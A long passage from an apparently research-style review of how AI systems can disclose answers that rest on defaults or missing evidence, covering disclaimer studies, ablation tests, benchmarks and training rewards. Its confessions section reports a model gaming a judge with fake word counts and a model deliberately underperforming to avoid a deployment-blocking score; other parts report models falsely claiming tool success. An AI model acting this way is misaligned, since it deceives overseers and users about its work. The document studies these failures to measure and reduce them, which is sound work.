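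Labelling each part of an answer separately also has drawbacks. A long answer with a dozen labels is tiring to read, and an unlabelled passage looks as though the system checked it. One compromise is to put a short mark beside the claim that the user can open for details. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred details that expanded within the conversation over pop-up panels, and they wanted sources linked to specific claims.

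There is little experimental evidence about where to place a disclaimer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5, and placement had no significant effect. The measure is doubtful, because the 3.12 came from passages that had no disclaimer. In written comments, some people took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident in the information as a result.

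Todkar attributes the weak effects partly to warning fatigue, but the study did not measure how responses changed as people saw the same warning repeatedly. Doctors' record of overriding drug safety alerts is better evidence that people learn to ignore warnings.

Highlighting doubtful passages also puts a disclosure beside the affected claim. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared highlighting with removing the passages or making them vague. If the year in "moving to Paris in 1950" was doubtful, for example, the vague version might mention only a move to another country in the 1950s. They gave 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was true, and could open a Wikipedia page to check it.

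| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1–5) | Felt they understood what the answers were based on (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 4.04 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| Sound parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.57 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 4.03 |

Removing the doubtful parts or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them, and to higher trust than any of the other three treatments. The treatment accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in judgements and 14% of the variation in trust, much larger effects than in Warren and colleagues' experiment. It did not significantly affect how often people opened the Wikipedia page.

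This is a serious argument for hiding weak content instead of labelling it, but it applies poorly to defaults. Human fact-checkers had identified the errors in advance, so removing those passages left an accurate text. A default is often true and useful, and hiding the 4% rate would leave the user with less information. A vague reply such as "most moles are harmless" would be accurate and might well gain the user's trust, but the user still wouldn't know that the photo was missing. Do and Geyer say their conclusions don't cover high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

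The last column of the table comes closest to measuring whether people understood what an answer was based on. The differences in that column were not significant, and people who received no information about reliability gave the highest average rating. People's own sense of understanding may therefore be a poor test of a disclosure.

Other experiments suggest that warnings can reduce reliance on correct answers as well as wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. They also cite a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which the effect of phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." depended heavily on the exact wording.

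None of these experiments tested a statement of basis. A direct test could show people one of the four mole replies with a button for resending the photo, then count how many use it. It should include people whose photos had arrived, to check whether they resend them needlessly. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to repeat the test with the same people over weeks.

### Answers in two voices

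When an answer draws on both a document and the model's memory, it can present them separately. The student with three questions about admission might read: "According to the course page, the course accepts your degree and requires 6.5 in English. The page doesn't cover average marks. From memory, similar courses usually require about 65%, but I have no information on this one." The student can rely on the first two answers and knows to ask the university about average marks.

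*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) develops answers in two voices for cases where the retrieved information may be wrong. In one example, from 2024, a search engine repeated a forum joke as advice to add glue to pizza sauce. Nothing in the answer showed that this advice conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

Their system works in four steps:

1. The model writes notes of relevant facts from memory. It does this six times, because a fact that appears every time is more likely to be knowledge than a guess.
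2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a verbal hedge to it.
3. The model reads the question, the retrieved information and the notes. It then reports what the retrieved information supports, what it remembers, and whether the two agree, complement each other or conflict, or whether the retrieved information is silent.
4. If the task needs a single answer, a selector estimates how likely each candidate is to be right. It picks the most likely one, or abstains if none is above 50%.

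The selector also uses a prior for how often the retrieved information is right, which the user can set. In odds, the adjustment is

new odds = old odds × (odds that the source is right in this setting / odds that it was right in the training data)

In the training data, sources were right a quarter of the time (odds of 1 to 3). Suppose the selector starts with a 40% chance that the retrieved answer is right (odds of 2 to 3). If sources in the new setting are right half the time, the answer's odds triple to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the selector can give it. If sources are right only a tenth of the time, the answer's odds fall to 2 to 9, or 18%, and the selector cannot give it.

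An AI system's choice between trusting a document and trusting its own memory can depend on a base rate. When it does, the disclosure should include that rate, for example "I assumed that pages like this are right about half the time."

Pham Van and Tran tested the system on questions where the information retrieved from a database was correct, missing, wrong or contradictory. They scored each method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Their system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternative. The gain came mainly from cases where the retrieved information was incomplete or wrong. With Qwen and wrong information, the system scored 17.9, while a model that read the information and answered scored −63.9.

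Adding the model's own answer helps only if the model is reasonably accurate on the subject. On housing law questions, where the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simple reading.

Two voices also don't fully explain an answer's basis, because "from memory" covers both remembered facts about the case and guesses from similar cases. The student needs to know that the 65% describes other courses. The hedges would also need changing, because the system deliberately overstates how likely useful notes are to be true and understates it for peripheral ones. A note with a 50% chance of being true may appear as 67% or 20%. This is meant to help the model use its notes, but a user who saw those figures would get the wrong odds. Pham Van and Tran measured whether answers were right but didn't measure whether people understood them.

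### Keeping a default marked as it passes between systems

A disclosure written for a person can be lost when another program copies only the answer. A case from Kansas that involved no language model shows how much harm this can do.

In 2002, the mapping company MaxMind started a service that estimates the location of internet addresses. When the service could narrow an address down only to the United States, it used a point near the middle of the country, rounded to 38.0000, −97.0000. That point was in the front yard of a farmhouse in Potwin, Kansas.

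More than 600 million addresses came to share this location, according to The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, an excerpt from Kashmir Hill's investigation. About 5,000 companies used the data. FBI agents, federal marshals, tax collectors and police looking for runaway children came to the farm, as did members of the public who thought scammers lived there. The owner and her tenants did not know why until Hill called.

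MaxMind's co-founder told Hill that the company had always advertised its data as accurate only to a city or postal code, and that it had not foreseen people using it to find households. But the coordinates did not include a warning about their accuracy. Four decimal places of latitude specify a point to within about 11 metres, while the true location could be anywhere in the country.

After Hill's inquiry, MaxMind moved the default to the middle of a lake. The tenants, James and Theresa Arnold, sued the company in 2016. Their lawyer told Courthouse News, in *Reporter Rescues Couple From Digital Hell*, that computers elsewhere still had the old location. He told Ars Technica, in *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*, that the sheriff's office had visited about a month earlier, although the error had been public for months. Customers often did not update their copies of the data.

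Moving the default to a lake protected households, but the database still gave exact coordinates for an address it could not locate. With a separate field marked "known only to country level", investigators would have known why they should not drive to those coordinates. Old copies of the data would also have included this warning, as long as the programs that used them kept the field.

Statisticians and engineers have long used data fields to mark values that were filled in rather than observed. When someone leaves a question blank in the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau may fill in a similar respondent's answer. The Bureau flags these values in its public data files, so researchers can keep them when estimating a total but exclude them when studying individual answers.

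Industrial equipment poses the same problem when a sensor stops working. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data, lets a system attach a status code to each value. One code marks a value substituted by hand, and another marks the last usable reading from a source that has stopped updating. Without the second code, an operator might mistake an hour-old temperature for a current one.

An AI system could attach a similar record to its answer about the mole:

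| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer | Benign |
| Probability of malignancy | 4% |
| Basis | Base rate for such moles |
| Missing evidence | Photo (upload failed) |
| Parts of the answer affected | All |
| What would settle it | A new photo |

A program that ranks patients by risk could then leave this patient unranked until the photo arrives, instead of comparing the 4% with results from photos the system had examined.

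Later programs also need a rule for passing the flag on. It is better to flag a result only if another plausible value would change it. If every result that used a flagged value inherited the flag, long chains of agents would soon flag nearly everything. In a travel plan that assumes the traveller lives in Palo Alto, the flight needs a flag, but a hotel near the conference does not.

Scientific tools often lose this kind of information before an agent receives it. Singh and colleagues audited biological databases and found that missing data or fields were the most common problem. One database's website showed which organism a model described, but its API returned an empty field. An agent using the API could wrongly report that nobody had recorded the organism. Singh and colleagues use the term "silent amplification" for a gap in one system that becomes a confident claim in the next.

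Sometimes the first system never recorded the gap and so can't pass it on, as with the failed searches that Li and colleagues studied in SilentProbe.

Software can add some of the missing flags by checking what an agent did. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this on agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 claims, once without the tools for navigating the document and once without the tools for cross-checking the answer. They then substituted an answer that would pass a check of the value alone. A detector that read the log of tool calls flagged all 50 runs.

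The test guaranteed a perfect score because the researchers had withheld exactly the tools that the detector looked for. The detector checks only whether the agent used a tool, so an agent that opened the wrong datasheet would pass. The production version of the service has a similar gap. It searches the source again for each quoted value, but raises a flag only if the search crashes, not if it fails to find the value.

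## Testing whether disclosures are accurate

Checking a system's disclosures requires measuring whether each answer depended on the case-specific evidence, then comparing the result with what the system told the user.

A tester cannot tell whether an answer depended on the evidence by reading the reply. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that, for any reply and the steps that led to it, two systems could produce both but respond differently if the evidence changed. A judge who sees only the reply and steps has to score the two systems the same. The tester therefore has to change the evidence and run the system again.

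### Ablation tests

For a question about a photo of a harmless mole, an ablation test has five steps:

1. Run the system on the original question and photo in two batches, to see how much its answers vary by chance.
2. Remove the photo and run it again.
3. Put a neutral picture in the photo's place, or a page of irrelevant text in place of a document. Unlike removal, this keeps the format of the input the same.
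4. Swap in a photo of a malignant mole.
5. Compare the distributions of answers. One measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer.

The table gives invented results for two systems, with 20 runs per row.

| Input | "Benign", system that reads photos | "Benign", system that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo, first batch | 20 | 20 |
| Original photo, second batch | 19 | 20 |
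| No photo | 20 | 20 |
| Neutral picture | 19 | 20 |
| Photo of a malignant mole | 2 | 20 |

For the first system, the distance between the two original batches is 0.05, and the distance from the first batch to the malignant photo is 0.90. Only the swap distinguishes the two systems. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers to a type of question with and without images, and taking no shift in the answers as a sign that the system isn't using the images. This comparison works over many moles, because about 108 in 1,000 photos would trigger a flag, but it can fail on a single mole whose photo agrees with the base rate.

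The batches should run on the same day. Mohammadi found that a model set to minimize randomness got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, and the opposite verdict in all three runs six days later.

Zhang and Li used this method on AI agents that analyse data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in cells and made versions of the data that kept, removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer. For each question they chose a statistic in advance, such as which cell type has the highest average activity for a gene, and recomputed it after each edit to confirm that the edit had worked. This check also led them to drop four other questions, because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer.

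Edits that preserved the evidence changed the Claude agents' answers no more often than a plain rerun did. The agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. When the evidence was reversed, the agents followed it in 61% of runs. Only 41% of runs met all three conditions: a right answer on the original data, a reaction when the evidence was removed, and an answer that followed the reversed evidence.

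The versions must differ only in the evidence. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents detected an edit from a file name left inside a compressed file. Abbas, Zia and Windridge had a similar problem in *Cited but Unused* (2026). They replaced a value, usually a date, in the passages a model had retrieved, then asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. At first they forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The corrected rates for six small open-weight models ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%.

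The swapped evidence should also be plausible, because a model may reject absurd evidence even if it normally relies on its documents. For one of these models, the measured rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away.

### Earlier forms of the method

Researchers first used ablation to find flaws in datasets. In 2018, two teams, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, studied tests in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. They hid the first sentence, which should have made the task impossible. On one popular dataset, a simple classifier still got about two-thirds of the answers right, twice the score from always choosing the most common label, because the people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in their wording. Such results are called partial-input baselines.

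Content-free prompts can show which answer a model favours by default. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 a classification prompt with "N/A" in place of the text to be classified. The label the model favoured was its default for that prompt, and they used the result to correct its answers to real inputs.

Both methods measure a general tendency, but each disclosure has to be accurate about a single answer. A partial-input baseline of 67%, for example, does not identify which of a model's answers depended on the hidden sentence.

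### Detection and false alarms

Suppose a tester asks each of 200 questions about photos twice, once with its photo and once without, and counts how often the reply says that the photo is missing.

| System | Discloses without photo | Discloses with photo | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 150 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 75% | 15% | 60 points |
| Always adds the caveat | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
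| Never adds it | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A test that used only the photo-free questions would rank the second system first, although its caveat carries no information. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points for the detection rate and 5 points for the false-alarm rate.

The difference is a useful summary, but it hides how rare failures are. If one upload in 200 fails, then among 40,000 users the example system correctly tells 150 that their photo is missing and wrongly tells 5,970 the same thing. Only one disclosure in 41 is true. Abbas and colleagues derive a rule for when flagging is worthwhile. If missing a real case is *c* times as bad as a false flag, the share of flags that are correct must exceed

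1 / (1 + *c*)

The example system passes only if *c* is about 40 or more, so testers should publish both rates as well as the difference. The model's own rates matter most for gaps that ordinary software can't detect.

Some existing results allow this calculation. In Zhou and colleagues' study of user suggestions, GPT-5 mini and the trained version of Qwen3-8B had similar detection rates, but the difference was 6 points for GPT-5 mini and 58 for Qwen3-8B.

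Zhang and Li's agents had to report whether the data supported their answers. After a reversal, 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. If we count any claim of less than full support as a disclosure, the detection rate is 87% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. These rates are encouraging, but the agents were asked directly, so the test did not measure whether they would volunteer the information.

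### Sources of error and how to control them

When the evidence agrees with the base rate or the model's memory, the control is to swap it for believable evidence that supports a different answer. One of Abbas and colleagues' models could produce 220 of the tested values without any documents, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. A model's ability to answer without a document is therefore weak evidence that it did not use the document. If no such believable evidence exists, the tester should record the case as undetermined, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did with unclear cases when labelling data for their mirage probes.

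A system may also ignore a photo it has and truthfully tell the user that its answer rests only on the base rate. The simple count above would treat this disclosure as a false alarm. The tester can again use the swap to check whether the photo affected the answer, and should count the disclosure as false only if the answer changes with the photo. If the system ignored the photo without saying so, the tester should count a missed disclosure. A claim that the photo never arrived is false if the system received it, even if the system ignored it.

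In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited photos, compared with 98% for human annotators. They wrongly gave that answer for 0.2% to 5.8% of the originals. Many of the errors on edited photos look like defaults, because the models reported a part that such objects usually have, though some could be failures of vision.

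A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question from its wording. Running each question without its evidence shows where this happens, but deleting every guessable question, as B-Clean does, discards many useful ones. It is better to disguise whatever makes the answer guessable. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten tasks, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

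A model may also remember evidence the tester has removed, which invented cases prevent. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a relevant paper among those supplied to a model. This reduced hedging in the answers by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the replaced paper, but by only 14 when it did.

When an answer mixes supported and unsupported parts, the tester can list the parts in advance, record which evidence covers each one, and change the evidence for one part at a time. Mohammadi scored parts separately in a pilot, which also showed why a single score for the whole answer can mislead. All 20 answers he checked scored below the maximum on a standard measure of faithfulness to a source, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. The measure counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement,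 so disclosing a gap lowered the score.

The last source of error is the judge, which is usually another model. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about Indian mutual funds that have several correct answers, depending on details the user left out. In one test, GPT-6.1 Sol judged answers based on ambiguously labelled data. It had the meaning of each data field, but not the meaning the user intended. It caught 40 of 44 answers that gave a figure the wrong name. But it passed 42 of 52 answers that assumed one reading of a vague question without saying so, which is the kind of error a disclosure test needs to find. It also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers.

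Judges can reward answers that ignore the evidence. When Zhang and Li gave a judge the benchmark's original answer key, the judge scored runs that followed reversed evidence above runs that ignored it only about 12% of the time. Instructing judges to grade whether the answer followed the evidence raised this above 70%. Scores can also depend on the judge. In Mohammadi's pilot, one judge put Claude Haiku 4.5 ten points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, while a second found no clear difference.

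Judges should see a record of what the system received, because they can't tell from the reply alone whether a photo was there. Two judges from different companies should score each reply. A person should also label a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, and measure agreement separately for replies with and without a disclosure, because a high overall figure can hide poor performance on the rarer kind.

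### What current benchmarks score

The usual tests of honesty don't measure whether an AI system accurately discloses that an answer rests on a default. The table shows how each test would treat the reply "Your mole is benign (96% confidence)" when the photo is missing.

| Type of test | What it measures | Treatment of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, such as AbstentionBench | Whether the model declines when it should | Fails it, but may also fail a reply that gives the 4% rate and mentions the missing photo |
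| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Passes it, if 96% of such moles are benign |
| Citation support | Whether a cited source agrees with the answer | Passes it, if it cites a journal for the rate |

Citation checks are especially weak evidence of where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues tested a common automatic check on claims whose origin they had established by swapping values. For all six models, the check did no better than chance at separating claims based on the passages from claims based on memory.

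Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing whether disclosures are accurate. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, including some with missing attachments. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. When they had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, that rate fell to 0.8%, and the share of replies that people judged useful rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

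*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) covered failures that are harder to notice. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records and made the tool return something unusable every time. With a typical prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but it did in 45% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. Across all types of failure, requiring a line that read "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer reduced misleading replies from 14.1% to 0.9%.

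The tools failed in every task of both benchmarks, so neither can measure false alarms. A system that wrote "FAILED" every time would score very well on the second. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark needs matching tasks in which the tool works.

The benchmark in *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) stores a preference such as "prefers short, simple answers" in an assistant's memory, then scores separately whether later answers leave out important warnings and whether the assistant tells the user that something is missing. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was told not to drop important information and to mention any omission, the share of answers with an undisclosed omission fell from 54% to 5%, but the share with any omission fell only from 68% to 58%. The instruction therefore mostly improved disclosure, not content. The main score counts only undisclosed omissions, so a system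 could get a perfect score by ending every answer with "I've left some details out."

*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell a first-hand report from hearsay before testing whether it preserves that distinction in its answer. Some models traced the sources perfectly, while others treated relayed reports as first-hand. A disclosure test could likewise ask the model, in a separate run, whether a photo arrived. This would distinguish models that don't notice a missing photo from models that notice but don't mention it.

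### A minimal test set

These benchmarks have most of the necessary parts, but none reports both detection and false-alarm rates for missing evidence and also checks whether the system used the evidence it had. A test set of 200 invented cases, each in three versions, could do all of this.

| Version | What the system receives | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The question and evidence for one answer | Uses the evidence and doesn't claim it is missing |
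| Missing | The question and a note that a file is attached, but no file | Says the evidence is missing and names any default it uses |
| Opposite | The question and evidence for another answer | Changes its answer to match |

Comparing the system's answers to the original and opposite versions shows whether it uses the evidence. The detection rate is how often the system discloses a default when the evidence is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it falsely discloses one in the other two versions. For yes-or-no questions like the one about the mole, the evidence supports the usual answer in one of those two versions and contradicts it in the other, so a system can't do well by always giving the usual answer.

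The test cases should include photos, documents and search results. About 50 should have two-part questions, with evidence missing for only one part. A few more should refer to an attached file that is missing but isn't needed to answer the question. A system that interrupts its answer to report the missing file is disclosing too much.

A test needs at least about 200 cases to be useful. If a system gives no false alarms in 200 cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%. With 50 cases, the limit would be about 6%, which is too high when real failures are rare.

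Five runs of each version would produce 3,000 replies per system. Luo and colleagues spent about $18 in total showing 904 photos to each of nine models, so at a similar price per reply the test would cost about $7 per system, plus the cost of judging. The prompt should not mention missing evidence or require a status line, since Sethi and colleagues found that a status line changes behaviour. A second round could add the status line to measure how much it helps.

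The results should include how often answers follow the evidence, the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, and how often a disclosure names the right default. The last figure matters because a system could correctly report that the photo is missing and then give the user the wrong base rate.

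## Training models to disclose defaults

A developer who can measure whether disclosures are accurate can use that measurement as a training reward. Most published methods instead train similar behaviors, such as stating accurate confidence, declining to answer or writing a separate report about the answer.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, a right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and earns

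reward = *s* − (*q* − *s*)²

where *s* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and is then *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The researchers call the method RLCR.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Ordinary training left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced the gap to 0.03, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. On six question sets not used in training, the gap was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after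 ordinary training.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained on maths problems. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 7 for a Llama model. Their own variant, in which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning, lowered accuracy by less than half as much.

A heavier penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If the squared term counts double, the average reward for an honest attempt becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average if it tries, but gets 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which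 rewards allow this. RLCR's does not, but the doubled version and a common logarithmic reward do.

They also showed this effect in a small model. On the hardest questions from a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, accuracy was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with RLCR's reward, 10% with the doubled penalty and 2% with the logarithmic one. By the end of training with rewards like the last two, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

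This trick doesn't work on RLCR, but RLCR doesn't reward a model for disclosing a default either. In the mole example, "benign" with 96% confidence gets an average reward of 0.9216, whether or not the reply mentions the missing photo. Looking at photos would add little to the reward. If every photo arrived, a system that read them and adjusted its confidence would average 0.932.

Tan and colleagues leave open how to score a model that lacks necessary information. The model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or it could guess with almost no confidence and point out that information is missing. In the mole example, the model should instead be 96% confident in its answer and still point out that information is missing.

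### Rewards for declining or asking

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reward a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", less than success but more than an error. Success earns 1, an error 0 and the fallback a value *c* between them. With standard training methods, some models learned to fall back every time. Once a model nearly always does one thing, these methods produce almost no signal to change it. The researchers' alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

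(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the training keeps pushing the model away from constant fallback.

On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model at its most cautious setting made errors on 8.9% of attempts, compared with 79.1% when training gave no reward for the fallback. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Nobody had labelled which problems were too hard, so the model learned from its own results when to abstain. Although it trained only on maths, it also abstained more appropriately on AbstentionBench at more cautious settings.

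That most cautious setting used *c* = 0.8, so it would still favour giving the default answer about the mole without marking it as a default, because that answer is right 96% of the time.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) more directly reward models for detecting missing information. Their models often detected a gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Some filled the gap with a typical value, such as "a common number of students on a campus", and calculated from it. The new reward deducts points for reasoning that continues after the model has detected the gap. Across four small models, abstention on unanswerable questions improved by about 15 to 18 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points.

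In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding disclosure. They removed a necessary fact from maths and logic problems and scored five kinds of response. The table applies their scheme to replies about the mole.

| Response | Reward | Equivalent reply about the mole |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 | "Please send the photo again." |
| Gives an answer that depends on it | 0.6 | "The risk is one in three if I flag the photo and under 1 in 200 if I don't." |
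| Declines | 0.3 | "I can't tell without the photo." |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | "Assuming yours is a typical mole, it's benign." |
| Invents the fact silently | −1.0 | "Your mole is benign." |

The last two replies give the same answer, so stating the assumption raises the score by 0.7. The scheme still penalizes a labelled default, which makes sense for a maths problem, where an assumed number is usually wrong, but less sense for a base rate the user could act on. To avoid the penalty, a reply that gave the 4% figure and asked for the photo would have to count as asking.

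Tong and colleagues scored models on new problems with the same scheme, multiplied by 100. Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, compared with 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know" and 8.7 after ordinary training. Its accuracy on answerable school maths fell from 93.9% to 91.5%, with smaller losses on two harder tests. The models learned early in training to decline, but took longer to learn to ask questions or give conditional answers. They handled gaps best when half of the training problems lacked a fact, but then did worse on ordinary maths, so the researchers settled on about 30%.

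### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a second output that the model writes after its answer when a system message requests it. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

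OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of its reports were already accurate. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying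 to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

In one experiment, the model's confessions improved even though the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to mislead the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge caught fewer and fewer of the bad answers, but the accuracy of the model's confessions to them eventually rose to nearly 100%.

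Barak and colleagues think this happened because an honest confession is easier to write and check than a convincing lie. Even if the model could fool the confession judge half the time, honesty would still earn more reward on average if the judge accepted true confessions more often than that.

Almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This seriously limits how well confessions can disclose defaults. A confession could reveal that a model noticed the photo was missing and answered anyway, but a model that described the photo as though it were there may sincerely report that it examined the photo as instructed.

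A judge that sees only the conversation might accept that report. OpenAI designed confession training for tasks where nobody knows whether the model complied, but a trainer who withholds a photo can tell whether it did. The trainer could give the judge a record of what the model received and add a question about missing evidence to the report. That question may be necessary, because Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer the report's questions honestly but omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

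OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models. A confession would help the user with the mole only if the app displayed it or used it to add a warning to the answer. Otherwise the confession would only be logged, and the user would still read "almost certainly benign".

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the answer further by training the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model answers. This prevents the reporter's training from harming the main answers, but it also means that training cannot teach the main model to mention a missing photo.

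Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has run similar experiments, is less convinced that confession training makes models more honest. Marks argues that training models to report honestly carries over to new situations, but only if the training includes situations where they would otherwise be dishonest. In the group's experiments, such training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests. Attempts to create a separate, honest-only output did no better than making the model's ordinary replies more honest.

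Marks suspects that OpenAI's training made confessions more thorough, since OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after it. One of them replied that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. Thoroughness may be what matters for unnoticed defaults, because a model that has overlooked a missing photo is not lying. Marks's first point probably still applies. Examples in which the model already mentions the missing photo would teach it little, so the training should concentrate on examples in which it doesn't.

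### A proposal for training on paired prompts

The method below is a proposal. It rewards disclosure in the answer itself, where the user will see it.

1. Take a question and its evidence, and make a second version without the evidence. Use each version equally often.
2. Have the model reply to both.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply says that the evidence is missing. The judge sees the question and the reply but does not know which version the model received.
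4. Give a reward of 1 if the disclosure matches the version, and −1 if it does not.

If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the average reward is

½ × (2*d* − 1) + ½ × (1 − 2*f*) = *d* − *f*

A tester would report this same difference between the rates, so a model earns nothing on average by always adding the caveat or by never adding it.

The training data must balance the versions with and without the photo. If it matched ordinary use and only one photo in 200 was missing, a model that never disclosed anything would get an average reward of 0.99.

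This reward can be added to RLCR's. If the new part has weight *w*, "96% likely benign" earns 0.9216 − *w* on average when the photo is missing, and "96% likely benign, but I haven't seen your photo" earns 0.9216 + *w*. Unlike the rewards for abstaining, this one lets the model still give the useful 96% figure.

A model might satisfy both conditions with a vague sentence such as "if your photo didn't arrive, this is only an estimate". Because the judge isn't told which condition applies, it should treat that sentence the same way each time, and the two rewards cancel out. A judge that was told the condition might accept the sentence as correct in both conditions.

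Accidental clues, such as a shorter prompt whenever the photo is missing, are harder to rule out. As in testing, the versions should differ only in the evidence, and the trainer should vary how that evidence goes missing. The judge should also require the reply to identify what is missing, and a separate check should compare any base rate in the reply with the correct one.

### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

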